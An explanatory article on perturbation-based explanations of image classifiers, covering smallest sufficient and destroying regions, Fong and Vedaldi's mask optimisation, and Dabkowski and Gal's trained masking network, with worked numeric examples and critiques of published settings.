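# Smallest sufficient regions and feature rankings as explanations of image classifiers

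## What does it mean for part of an image to be enough for a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "seal", "tabby cat" or "bedroom". The classifiers in this literature are neural networks that learn to classify pictures from labelled photographs, usually those in ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Nobody can tell from a network's millions of parameters why it classified a particular photograph as a seal, so researchers often change the picture and observe how the result changes, without examining the network's internals. Some look for the smallest part of the picture that still gives the same result when the rest is removed. Others score each part by its effect on the result and rank the parts.

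Both groups worry that a classifier can be right for a bad reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which only the polar bear photographs contain snow. A classifier could then reach 100% accuracy on polar bears by detecting only snow. We couldn't tell this from its accuracy, but we might find out by cutting the bear out of the picture and running the classifier again.

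### Probabilities, log-odds and decisions

The network first computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into predicted probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write S_c for the score of class c, which gives

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over all classes, so the probability of "seal" can rise because the seal score rose or because the scores of other classes fell.

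Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, and some methods instead use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.53 adds 0.12 to the log-odds, while an equal increase from 0.96 to 0.99 adds about 1.4.

Users of a classifier often want only a yes-or-no decision, which comes from comparing the predicted probability with a threshold, say 0.9. A common alternative is to choose the class with the highest probability, however low that is.

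### The two regions

To remove part of an image one needs a mask, an array over the image with values from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it. The network still expects a full-size picture, so something has to fill the holes. That filler is the reference image: a blur, a flat colour, noise or generated content. With x for the image, m for the mask and r for the reference image, the classifier receives

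$$m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r$$

where the circled dot means multiplication pixel by pixel.

A saliency map is any array over the image that marks how much each place matters. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the term for methods that give every pixel an importance score, but people also publish masks under the same name. A reader can't tell the two apart from the heatmap alone.

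Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that on its own still gets the classifier's confident prediction, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal ends the confident prediction. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) had just proposed searches for both in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They called the search for the sufficient region the preservation game and the search for the destroying region the deletion game.

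The two searches can find very different pixels, as Dabkowski and Gal show with a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is tiny. It leaves only one seal visible, little more than part of a face with whiskers, which a person would struggle to recognise. The classifier still gives "seal" more than 90%. The destroying region is much larger and removes all the evidence for seals. This difference makes sense when a photograph contains more than one seal, because a single face is enough to keep the prediction, so every face must be removed to end it.

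### Three patches

In a made-up example, an image has three patches, A, B and C, and the predicted probability of its class depends on which patches remain.

| Patches kept | Predicted probability | Log-odds | Decision at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | −2.94 | no |
| A | 0.60 | 0.41 | no |
| B | 0.10 | −2.20 | no |
| C | 0.10 | −2.20 | no |
| A, B | 0.65 | 0.62 | no |
| A, C | 0.65 | 0.62 | no |
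| B, C | 0.95 | 2.94 | yes |
| A, B, C | 0.98 | 3.89 | yes |

At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient region is B and C together. The smallest destroying region is a single patch, either B or C, since removing one of them leaves a score of 0.65. This is the reverse of the seal photograph, because B and C are useless without each other. Patch A is in neither region.

A ranking would instead score all three patches, including A, by how much each affects the predicted probability. Some scoring methods even rank A first, because A alone raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60.

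Both regions depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.5 makes A alone sufficient, at 0.60, so the smallest sufficient region becomes A, which was not part of it before. The smallest destroying region grows to two patches, either A and B or A and C.

Researchers disagree on where to draw this line. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) counts a set of image segments as sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the original score. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that if the classifier gave the whole image a low probability, a set of patches can pass this kind of test even when another class scores higher, and that almost any set passes if the required fraction is low enough. They instead require the kept pixels to reproduce the original top class, but acknowledge that its probability can then be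 very low. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give an example where "washbasin" remains the top class, but the classifier's confidence falls from 0.60 on the whole image to 0.04 on the sufficient pixels. They therefore add an optional requirement that the pixels also keep a chosen fraction of the original confidence. This combination seems the most sensible of the three tests, and it is closest to what Dabkowski and Gal meant by "confident".

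*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) sets a stricter condition than the one for a destroying region. It calls a set necessary only if removing it brings the output close to what the classifier gives when every feature is removed. In the example, that means close to 0.05. Removing B alone leaves the output at 0.65, which is far too high; A must also be removed, along with B or C. This definition is useful for finding what carries all the evidence, but not for finding what would flip the decision.

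*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) restates a result from logic-based explanation that links the two kinds of region. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and a destroying set is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is destroying. Every subset-minimal sufficient set shares at least one member with every subset-minimal destroying set, and would fail to do so if any of its members were removed. The same is true with "sufficient" and "destroying" swapped. In the table, the sufficient set {B, C} shares a patch with both destroying sets, {B} and {C}, and each of those shares a patch with {B, C}.

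This rule holds for the table because adding a patch never lowers the probability. A classifier with that property is monotonic, and Kelly and Chockler prove that for such classifiers every sufficient set overlaps every destroying one. If the two sets were disjoint, removing the destroying set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the extra pixels around it could not change the prediction.

Real image classifiers are not monotonic, so adding more of the image to a sufficient set of pixels can change the classification. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that a standard network classified as "ladybug", as it did the whole photograph. When they put back another ten or twenty pixels, the classification changed to "newt". So "enough" in this literature means only that the pixels produce the same classification when the rest of the image is removed in one particular way.

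### Methods before 2017

Simonyan and colleagues rank pixels by their influence on the class score. They approximate the score near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. A pixel's value in the saliency map is the size of its derivative, using the largest across the colour channels. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, so it is very fast.

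A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to the image, but removing a patch is a large change. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a linear classifier would have the same gradient map for every image, so the map can hardly explain any one of them. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, add that a pixel can have a large derivative even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image, in which case removing the pixel would not change the prediction.

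Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made larger changes by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top class became "tennis ball". With the three patches, their procedure would record a drop of 0.33 for B, 0.33 for C and only 0.03 for A. But it tests only one place at a time. If an image shows two seals and either is enough for the prediction, covering one may change almost nothing, and the resulting map could be nearly blank over both.

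Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) introduced the closest precursor to the smallest sufficient region, the minimal image representation, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They cut an image into segments and removed them one by one, each time choosing the segment whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The minimal representation was what remained just before that point. They repeated this with a database in which people had outlined every object, using a network trained on 205 kinds of scene. The minimal representation kept the bed in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%, and it kept the bookcase in 96% of bookstores. These figures fit the idea that the network recognises scenes largely by their objects, though they come from a stepwise search that never reconsiders a removal.

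In the three-patch example with a threshold of 0.5, Zhou's procedure removes A first, because that lowers the probability only to 0.95. It then stops with B and C, since removing either would lower the probability to 0.10. The result is subset-minimal, but A alone would have been enough.

### Three choices behind every explanation by removal

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods, including sliding squares, stepwise removal and the two games of 2017, as combinations of three choices: how to remove features, which output of the model to study, and how to summarise the results. In the longer *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues (2020) stress that any option for one choice can go with any option for the others, and that a method is not fully specified until its designer has made all three. The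 scheme does not cover gradient maps, because they do not remove features.

The methods below all study the model's prediction for the class of interest, and differ in the other two choices.

| Method | What replaces removed pixels | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | a flat value | the drop in output for each patch removed alone |
| Zhou and colleagues | an extension of neighbouring pixels | a small set that keeps the output high |
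| Fong and Vedaldi, deletion game | a blur | a small set whose removal makes the output low |
| Dabkowski and Gal | default values | a split: high output from the kept part, low from the rest |

The choice of output can change the explanation even when nothing else changes. Trędowicz and colleagues ran the same search for sufficient pixels three times on one image, preserving first the class probability, then the network's internal summary of the whole image, and then its description of each small patch. The three masks marked different areas. Covert and colleagues note that a method can also use log-odds as the output instead of probability.

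A summary of some kind is unavoidable, because d features have 2^d subsets. Three patches give the eight rows of the table above, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features and no one could print its table. Covert and colleagues sort the summaries into attribution, which gives each feature a number, and selection, which returns a set. Writing u(S) for the output when only the features in S remain, they express the search for a smallest sufficient region as

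$$S^* = \arg\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(S) \ge t$$

The user has to supply the threshold t. Attribution doesn't need a threshold, which is one reason a ranking can give weight to patch A while the region at t = 0.9 leaves it out.

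## How did Fong and Vedaldi find the region for a single image?

Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier responds to certain inputs. One rule might be that a network labels an image "robin" if and only if it shows a robin. Another might be that rotating an image never changes its label. Anyone can test a rule by counting how often it fails on a sample of images, so explanations can be compared by accuracy, just as classifiers are. A computer can also search for good rules by minimising their average error plus a penalty for complexity.

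A rule can be accurate and simple but still useless. For example, "rotating the image by at most θ degrees does not change the answer" is always true when θ is 0, so Fong and Vedaldi would look for the largest angle at which the rule still holds. For their masks, the rule is "blurring this region ruins the prediction." Anyone can test it by blurring the region, but it is uninformative if the region is the whole image, so they look for the smallest region that makes the rule true.

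### From gradients to deletions

A rule about one photograph only has to hold for images close to it. If x₀ is the photograph and f the classifier's output, the obvious candidate is the linear approximation

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \langle \nabla f(x_0),\, x - x_0 \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up. This is the rule behind the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The map of a linear classifier, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, never changes because the gradient is always w. Suppose two pixels both have weight 2, and in this photograph the first has brightness 0.9 and the second 0. The gradient map gives both pixels a 2, even though the second adds nothing to the score.

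The map fails because the gradient covers every possible change to the pixels, including brightening the dark one. Someone who asks which parts of a picture mattered wants to know what happens when parts go missing. Fong and Vedaldi therefore multiply the photograph by a mask m and differentiate with respect to the mask instead, starting from a mask of all ones:

$$\left.\frac{\partial f(x_0 \odot m)}{\partial m}\right|_{m=1} = \nabla f(x_0) \odot x_0$$

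The two pixels now get 1.8 and 0. In a linear classifier, these numbers equal the score lost by setting each pixel to zero, but in a neural network they only describe the effect of dimming each pixel very slightly. Fong and Vedaldi therefore deleted whole regions and measured the result.

### The two objectives

They considered three ways to delete: a flat average colour, random noise and a blur. The first two mix the photograph with a reference image, as in the formula of the previous section. The blur works a little differently, because each pixel gets its own amount. Writing Φ(x₀; m) for the edited photograph and g for a Gaussian blur of the stated width, pixel u becomes

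$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = \int g_{\sigma_0 (1 - m(u))}(v - u)\, x_0(v)\, dv$$

with σ₀ = 10. A pixel with mask value 1 stays sharp and a pixel with value 0 gets the full blur. The formula printed in 2017 has m(u) where this one has 1 − m(u), which would blur exactly the pixels that the mask keeps under the other two fillers. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, her doctoral thesis, describes the masks with 1 for fully blurred, so anyone comparing published heatmaps should check which way round they are.

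In the deletion game, the computer searches for the mask that solves

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Here f_c is the predicted probability of class c, and the first term adds up how much the mask removes. The weight λ sets the price of removal. The preservation game charges for what the mask keeps and rewards a high probability:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

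Neither formula contains a threshold. The user chooses λ instead, and this can lead to a different region. Take the three patches of the previous section and add a penalty of λ = 0.2 to the probability for each patch removed. The total is 0.98 with nothing removed, 0.2 + 0.65 = 0.85 with B removed, and 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.50 with A and B removed. This last total is the minimum, and removing A and C gives the same total. But at a threshold of 0.9, B alone was a smallest destroying region. No value of λ would select B alone, because its total is lower than that of removing nothing only if λ is below 0.33, and lower than that of removing A and B only if λ is above 0.55.

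The deletion game penalizes all the probability that remains, so it tends to keep removing evidence after the decision has flipped. In this example, it selects the same pair as the stricter definition of a necessary set. The preservation game at λ = 0.2 keeps B and C, which is the smallest sufficient region at a threshold of 0.9. For λ between 0.35 and 0.55, it keeps only A.

Fong and Vedaldi's paper introduced the search for a sufficient region but tested it very little. Nearly all of its evidence comes from the deletion game, which destroys regions. In *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, they compare masks from both games and judge by eye that the deletion masks are better. They explain that an image nearly always has some evidence for the class that a mask can delete. But if the network gave the class a low probability originally,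 a preservation mask has to raise it, which may be hard to do without introducing artefacts. A few of the preservation searches were also numerically unstable.

### Masks that fool the network

Minimising the deletion objective as it stands often gives a bad mask. A mask with fine detail adds patterns to the image as well as removing parts of it. Neural networks can respond erratically to patterns that never occur in photographs, and a search over masks can find such patterns.

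In one of Fong and Vedaldi's two examples, GoogLeNet, a standard ImageNet network at the time, gave a photograph of a cup of espresso a probability of 0.9964. The search found a mask that reduced this to 0.0000 by drawing delicate swirls along the rim of the cup. In the other photograph, of a maypole, the probability fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000, but the mask left the pole unchanged and put sharp shapes in the sky. Both masks are correct as predictions about the network, since editing the images in this way does destroy the classification, but we can't learn from them where the evidence for the maypole was.

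Fong and Vedaldi made several changes to avoid such masks. One was to use the blur as the default filler, because a flat colour or noise can create strong colour contrasts at the edge of a mask. The sharp shapes in the maypole's sky came from a flat colour.

Fong and Vedaldi also limited the detail that a mask can contain. The computer searches over a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, then enlarges it eightfold to cover the 224 by 224 pixel image and smooths the result. This leaves 784 values to choose instead of 50,176 and rules out patterns at the scale of single pixels.

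Coarse cells can still form a speckled or jagged pattern, which is why the objective also includes total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. Finally, they shift the image by a few pixels at random, relative to the mask, each time they run the network. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the rim of a cup will then fail on most runs, whereas a mask that covers the whole cup will still work. The full deletion objective is

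$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[ f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau);\, M)) \big]$$

where M is the enlarged and smoothed mask, τ is the random shift, and 𝔼 means the average over shifts. The middle term takes the difference between each cell and its neighbours, raises it to the power β and adds up the results.

These defences reduce the risk of artefacts but do not remove it. The maypole search already used the weights λ₁ and λ₂ that became the default, and shapes still appeared in the sky, so the penalties alone were not enough to prevent them. However, that search also used a flat colour and lowered the scores of the network's top five classes at once.

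### The search step by step

With the default settings, the search on GoogLeNet runs as follows.

1. Place a removed disc at the centre of the image and try radii of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 175 pixels. Choose the smallest disc that closes at least 99% of the gap between the probability for the original image and the probability for a fully blurred one. If no disc does so, start with everything removed.
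2. Soften the edge of the disc and shrink it to 28 by 28 cells.
3. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image, smooth it, and shift the image by a whole number of pixels from 0 to 3.
4. Blur the image as the mask directs, run the network and compute the objective.
5. Work out the derivative of the objective with respect to each of the 784 cells, and adjust them all with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value. The learning rate is 0.1.
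6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 300 iterations in all.

The penalty weights are λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01, with β = 3. Fong and Vedaldi also tried starting from random values and from masks filled with 0, 0.5 or 1, and found that a disc roughly covering the object worked best.

Step 5 needs derivatives, so the method doesn't work on a classifier that only returns its answers, even though the paper's title calls the classifier a black box. The search is also far slower than computing a gradient map, because it needs about 300 backward passes instead of one.

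### The objective in numbers

The size penalty could be a sum over the 784 cells or over the 50,176 pixels, which would make it 64 times larger. It is probably over the cells, because the supplement recommends a larger λ₁ for smaller masks, which have fewer cells to add up.

In a made-up example, a classifier assigns an image to a class with probability 0.95. One mask removes a square of 10 by 10 cells with a hard edge. Another fully removes the central 6 by 6 cells and surrounds them with three rings, each one cell wide, with values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Either mask reduces the probability to 0.02, and blurring the whole image reduces it to 0.

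| Mask | Size penalty | Total variation penalty | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 0.9500 | 0.9500 |
| Hard-edged square | 0.0100 | 0.4000 | 0.0200 | 0.4300 |
| Soft-edged square | 0.0086 | 0.0225 | 0.0200 | 0.0511 |
| Everything removed | 0.0784 | 0 | 0 | 0.0784 |

For the soft-edged square, the removed amounts add up to 36 + 21 + 18 + 11 = 86 cells, and 86 × 0.0001 = 0.0086. Its rings create 144 places where neighbouring cells differ by 0.25. Each contributes 0.25³, so they sum to 2.25, and multiplying by the weight of 0.01 gives 0.0225. The hard-edged square has only 40 places where neighbouring cells differ, but the difference at each is 1, so the penalty is 0.40.

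This large gap comes from β = 3. Splitting a step from 0 to 1 into four equal steps divides its penalty by 16, whereas with β = 1 the penalty would stay the same. The masks are therefore blobs with blurry outlines, which give little information about where the evidence begins and ends.

In the table, removing everything gives an objective of 0.0784, only slightly higher than the good mask's and much lower than the hard-edged square's. The size penalty is so small that the search will remove an extra cell if this lowers the probability by just over 0.0001 and the mask stays smooth. If the penalty were summed over pixels, the objective would be 5.02 for removing everything and 0.59 for the soft-edged square. Someone who copies the published weights into a program that averages the penalty or sums it over pixels is therefore solving a different problem.

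### Spoons, trucks and sunglasses

In the paper's opening example, a learned mask lowers GoogLeNet's probability for "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007 by blurring a small part of the photograph. Because such examples are easy to check, Fong and Vedaldi use them to compare their masks with heatmaps from other methods. In one photograph, the probability for "pickup truck" was 0.717, and another method's heatmap highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability to 0.850, while blurring a box based on their own mask, around the upper part of the truck, lowered it to 0.018.

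The best-known case is a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", of a jar of sauce and a spoon on a plate. The mask picked out the spoon. To check this, Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around each object separately. Blurring the jar lowered the label's probability from 0.610 to 0.351, and blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They suggest that ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. They give no count, so this explanation is a guess. The spoon's effect on this photograph is well supported, because the box test doesn't depend on the search that produced the mask.

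Fong and Vedaldi call the spoon, the top of the truck and the face of a Pekinese dog "minimally sufficient parts". But they found these parts with the deletion game, which tests whether the prediction holds when a part is removed. The figures for this photograph don't show whether GoogLeNet would still predict "chocolate sauce" from the spoon alone.

The supplement makes a similar mistake when it lists as failures masks that cover only a small portion of a vestment or a passenger car. A smallest destroying region need not cover the whole object, so if blurring that portion ended the prediction, the search succeeded. A mask that highlighted the grass in a photograph of a fence may also correctly show what the network used.

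Another example in the supplement is harder to accept. GoogLeNet recognised "sunglasses" in only 4 of the 50 validation images of that class, but Fong and Vedaldi found that the masks highlighted glasses in most of the 50, and concluded that the network had learned a reasonable concept of sunglasses. In 30 of these images the network gave the class a probability below 0.05, so deleting parts of the image could hardly lower it. At a probability of 0.000, the objective rewards a mask that removes nothing. The masks for images where the network gave the class a higher probability are better evidence.

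### Tests on thousands of images

A few striking photographs might not be representative, so Fong and Vedaldi also ran larger tests, again on GoogLeNet in 2017. They first checked whether the masks relied on fine detail. They smoothed each mask further, applied a series of thresholds so that every pixel was either kept or removed, and tested the results on 5,000 ImageNet images. The probability fell quickly as the removed region grew, whether the filler was blur, a flat colour or noise. The search had used only blur, so this is good evidence that most of the masks did not depend on an artefact of one filler.

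Fong and Vedaldi next compared the sizes of the regions that different methods found. They turned each heatmap into boxes by thresholding it at several levels and drawing the tightest box around what remained. Then they blurred each box and recorded the smallest one that caused a given drop in probability. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average for drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, ahead of gradient maps, sliding squares and four other methods. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because only their search had minimised the probability under the same blur that they used for scoring. The test shows that the search did what it was designed to do better than the alternatives, but not that its boxes were the smallest possible.

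They had also noticed that masks for animals seemed to cover faces more than feet. To test this, they used 3,558 images from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the eyes and feet, and averaged the mask values in a small window around each mark. The average was lower for eyes than for feet in all 76 classes, so the masks removed more of the eyes. The supplement gives the average ratio of foot values to eye values for each group of animals.

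| Group | Classes | Feet-to-eyes ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

Individual classes varied more, from 3.82 for tigers to 1.07 for bison, where eyes and feet were almost equal. The result held in all 76 classes, so it is unlikely to be chance. But every search started from a disc at the centre of the image, and feet are often near the bottom edge, so some of the difference could come from the starting mask. The comparison does not control for position.

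The last of these tests used adversarial images, to which an attacker has added a faint pattern that causes a misclassification. The masks for such images looked abnormal. Fong and Vedaldi trained a second network, AlexNet, to tell clean images from adversarial ones using only the heatmap. It classified 93.6% of 1,000 test images correctly, much better than with heatmaps from other methods. In 40.64% of 5,000 cases, applying the mask to an adversarial image also restored the label GoogLeNet had given the clean version. They tried only one kind of attack, by an attacker who was not trying to fool the detector, so these figures are weak evidence about security. The results suggest that the region responsible for a false prediction looks different from one responsible for a normal prediction.

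### Why the masks are poor at finding objects

Researchers often judge heatmaps by how well they locate the object. In the localisation test, they draw a box from the heatmap and count an error if it overlaps too little with a box a person drew. In the pointing game, the highest point of the heatmap must land on an object of the right class. Fong and Vedaldi ran both tests for completeness, but did not expect to do well in either. The deletion game is meant to find the smallest part that matters, which may be the face of a dog, or a misleading association such as the spoon.

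| Method | Localisation error (%) | Pointing precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 43.2 | 37.49 |
| Gradient map | 41.7 | 36.40 |
| Guided backprop | 42.0 | 32.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 41.10 |
| Sliding square | 48.6 | 44.50 |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0 | 41.78 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 57.0 | 50.95 |
| Centre of the image | – | 27.93 |

Guided backprop, Grad-CAM and the two excitation methods all build a heatmap from signals inside the network. The localisation figures cover about 50,000 ImageNet images and use one of three ways to turn a heatmap into a box. The mask's error was similar with the other two, at 44.0% and 43.1%. The pointing figures cover about 20,000 images from COCO, a dataset of busier scenes with several objects. For both tests, Fong and Vedaldi changed the settings so that the mask would cover more of each object, by lowering the scores of the top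 five classes together and raising the size weight to 0.001. With the default settings, the localisation error was 46.0%.

The two tests rank the methods differently. Contrastive excitation backprop is the best at pointing and the worst at localisation. This alone is a reason not to read either column as a measure of how well a method explains the network.

Fong later gave a stronger reason. If a network recognises dumbbells partly by the arms that usually hold them, a perfectly accurate explanation would highlight the arms. It would score lower on a localisation test because it missed the dumbbell.

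But this doesn't fully explain the poor pointing score. Fong and Vedaldi also tried sliding a soft-edged disc across the image and blurring the area beneath it, which scored 45.41%. This method used the same kind of blur with a much cruder search, yet it beat the learned mask by almost 8 points. They concluded that the choice of blur was sound and that their implementation struggled on this task. They had noticed that the masks did badly on very small objects, and attributed this to the size and total variation penalties, which work best for large, clearly visible objects.

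### Would the same mask come out twice?

The method has many settings for the user to choose. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how much these settings matter, using 1,735 ImageNet images and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to withstand small adversarial changes. For each image, they compared the mask from the default settings with masks from altered settings.

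Stopping the search after 10, 150 or 450 steps instead of 300 dramatically changed the masks for ordinary networks, whereas the search on hardened networks settled within about 10 steps. Changing the strength of the blur also dramatically changed the masks for ordinary networks. A wider blur made the masks for ResNet-50 noisier and more scattered, but made those for its hardened version smoother and more compact. Part of the instability therefore comes from the network being explained, and a better search wouldn't necessarily remove it.

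Bansal and colleagues also criticise the starting disc, which they say biases the search strongly towards one type of explanation. Other users avoid this by starting from random values, but then the mask depends on the random seed. Bansal and colleagues found that the seed mattered far less than the other settings. They scored each set of masks by how fast the probability rises as the highlighted pixels are restored to a blank image. Changing the number of steps moved the average score 74 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the blur moved it 16.6 times as much. But averages over a dataset can hide large differences between masks for the same image, and someone who wants to understand one photograph sees only one mask. It would be sensible to run the search several times with different settings and trust only the parts of the mask that recur. *Explaining image classifiers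 by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal, 2020) proposes a variant with four fewer settings.

In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) compare masks from Fong and Vedaldi's original 2017 method with those of a newer method on 60 ImageNet images. The old masks always formed a single connected region, which they attribute to the smoothness penalty. This is a serious limit for the deletion game, because if a photograph shows two seals far apart, a single region can only cover both by also covering everything in between.

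Some of the old masks missed the object entirely or had an unnatural speckled look. The comparison with the newer method isn't quite fair, because the two methods explained different networks, but Fong and colleagues offer a likely cause of these failures, a conflict between the size penalty and the smoothness penalty. Shrinking a blob either steepens its edge, which increases the smoothness penalty, or weakens its centre, which removes less evidence, and no single pair of weights suits every image. The newer method fixes the area of the mask in advance and drops the size penalty.

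## How did Dabkowski and Gal predict the region in a single pass?

Fong and Vedaldi's search starts from scratch for every image. Dabkowski and Gal object that the search is too slow for uses such as video, since it normally takes more than 100 iterations per image. They also object that it overfits the mask to one image, and that the heavy smoothness penalty needed to prevent artefacts makes the mask blurry.

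They therefore trained a second neural network to draw the masks. It learns from many photographs and then produces the mask for a new one in a single pass. A trick that fools the classifier on one photograph will rarely work on thousands, so the network does better by learning which parts of an image the classifier usually relies on. Dabkowski and Gal admit that the network could in theory still learn to draw adversarial masks, but say this is hard in practice.

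Learning from many photographs also has a drawback. After training, the masking network never runs the classifier, so its mask is only a prediction of how the classifier would respond. If the classifier relies on something unusual in one photograph, the masking network may miss it. Anyone who uses such a mask should check it by running the classifier on the masked photograph.

### One mask for two tasks

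Fong and Vedaldi had separate objectives for preserving and destroying a prediction. Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask that does both, because they considered it more informative. In the notation of the previous section, let p_keep = f_c(Φ(x; m)) be the probability of class c when only the kept region remains, and p_rest = f_c(Φ(x; 1 − m)) its probability when that region has gone. The masking network learns to minimise

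$$-\log p_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{rest}}^{\lambda_4} + \lambda_2\, AV(m) + \lambda_1\, TV(m)$$

The four terms work as follows.

- −log p_keep is low when the classifier recognises class c from the kept region alone. It makes the region sufficient.
- The term with p_rest is low when the classifier no longer recognises class c without the region. It makes the region destroying.
- AV(m) is the average mask value, which makes the kept region small.
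- TV(m) is the total variation, here with squared differences.

For ImageNet they set λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3. Because the exponent λ₄ is below 1, reducing an already small probability still lowers the objective noticeably. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent. Training therefore pushes the network to cover even the last traces of the object.

A mask that must do both tasks is not necessarily the smallest region for either, as the three patches from the first section show. The totals below leave out smoothness and area.

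| Patches kept | Probability from kept patches | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency term | Destroying term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4.29 | 4.34 |
| A, B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.51 | 2.94 |
| A, B, C | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

B and C form the smallest sufficient region at a threshold of 0.9, but no area penalty can make them minimise the objective, because A and B cover the same area and have a lower total. In the photograph of seals, the objective would favour a mask that covers every seal, although one face is enough for the classifier. We should therefore expect these masks to cover whole objects more often than smallest sufficient regions do.

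The weights for the other two terms, λ₁ = 10 for smoothness and λ₂ = 0.001 for area, can hardly be right as printed. The network produces masks of 56 by 56 cells. If a mask keeps a square of 20 by 20 cells, neighbouring values differ by 1 at 80 places along the square's edge, so the smoothness penalty is 800. Keeping the entire image gives a total penalty of only 0.001 from these two terms, so a network trained with these weights should keep everything. If the weights are swapped, the square's penalties are 0.08 for smoothness and 1.28 for area, while the entire image's penalty is 10. The published masks are small and sharp, so a swap in print seems likely, and anyone who reimplements the method should test both versions.

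### The masking network

The network is a U-Net, a design that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid, reusing finer features along the way. It takes a photograph and the name of a class and produces the mask in four steps.

1. The encoder, a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, computes features at five scales. At the coarsest scale, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 places. The encoder's weights stay fixed.
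2. A filter weakens the features at places that don't match the requested class. The network learns a vector C_s for each class s. If X_ij is the feature vector at place (i, j), the filter returns X_ij σ(X_ijᵀC_s), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Upsampling blocks repeatedly double the resolution. Each one adds the encoder's features from the matching scale, which helps to recover sharp outlines.
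4. The last block returns two numbers, a and b, for each of 56 by 56 cells. The mask value is |a| / (|a| + |b|), and the network enlarges the result fourfold to cover the photograph.

Dabkowski and Gal trained the masking network on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. Training requires derivatives from the classifier but does not change its weights. Each classifier needs its own masking network, so they trained three, for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

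At first, Dabkowski and Gal always gave the network the correct class of the photograph. It learned to ignore the class and mask the most prominent object, since that object nearly always belonged to the correct class. To fix this, they gave the network a fake class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases. An empty mask minimizes that penalty, so the network has to use the class it is given. In their examples, the trained network returns an empty mask for "Irish setter" when the photograph contains no setter.

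This fix may make the method less useful for explaining wrong predictions than correct ones. The masking network has learned to return an empty mask for classes that are absent from the photograph, so if the classifier mistakes a cushion for a cat, the mask may not show which pixels led to "cat".

Dabkowski and Gal also randomly chose a new reference image to replace the pixels each time they removed some. Half the time it was a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise it was a random colour with added noise. A mask that exploits one reference image would fail with others, and they report that varying the reference image greatly improved the masks.

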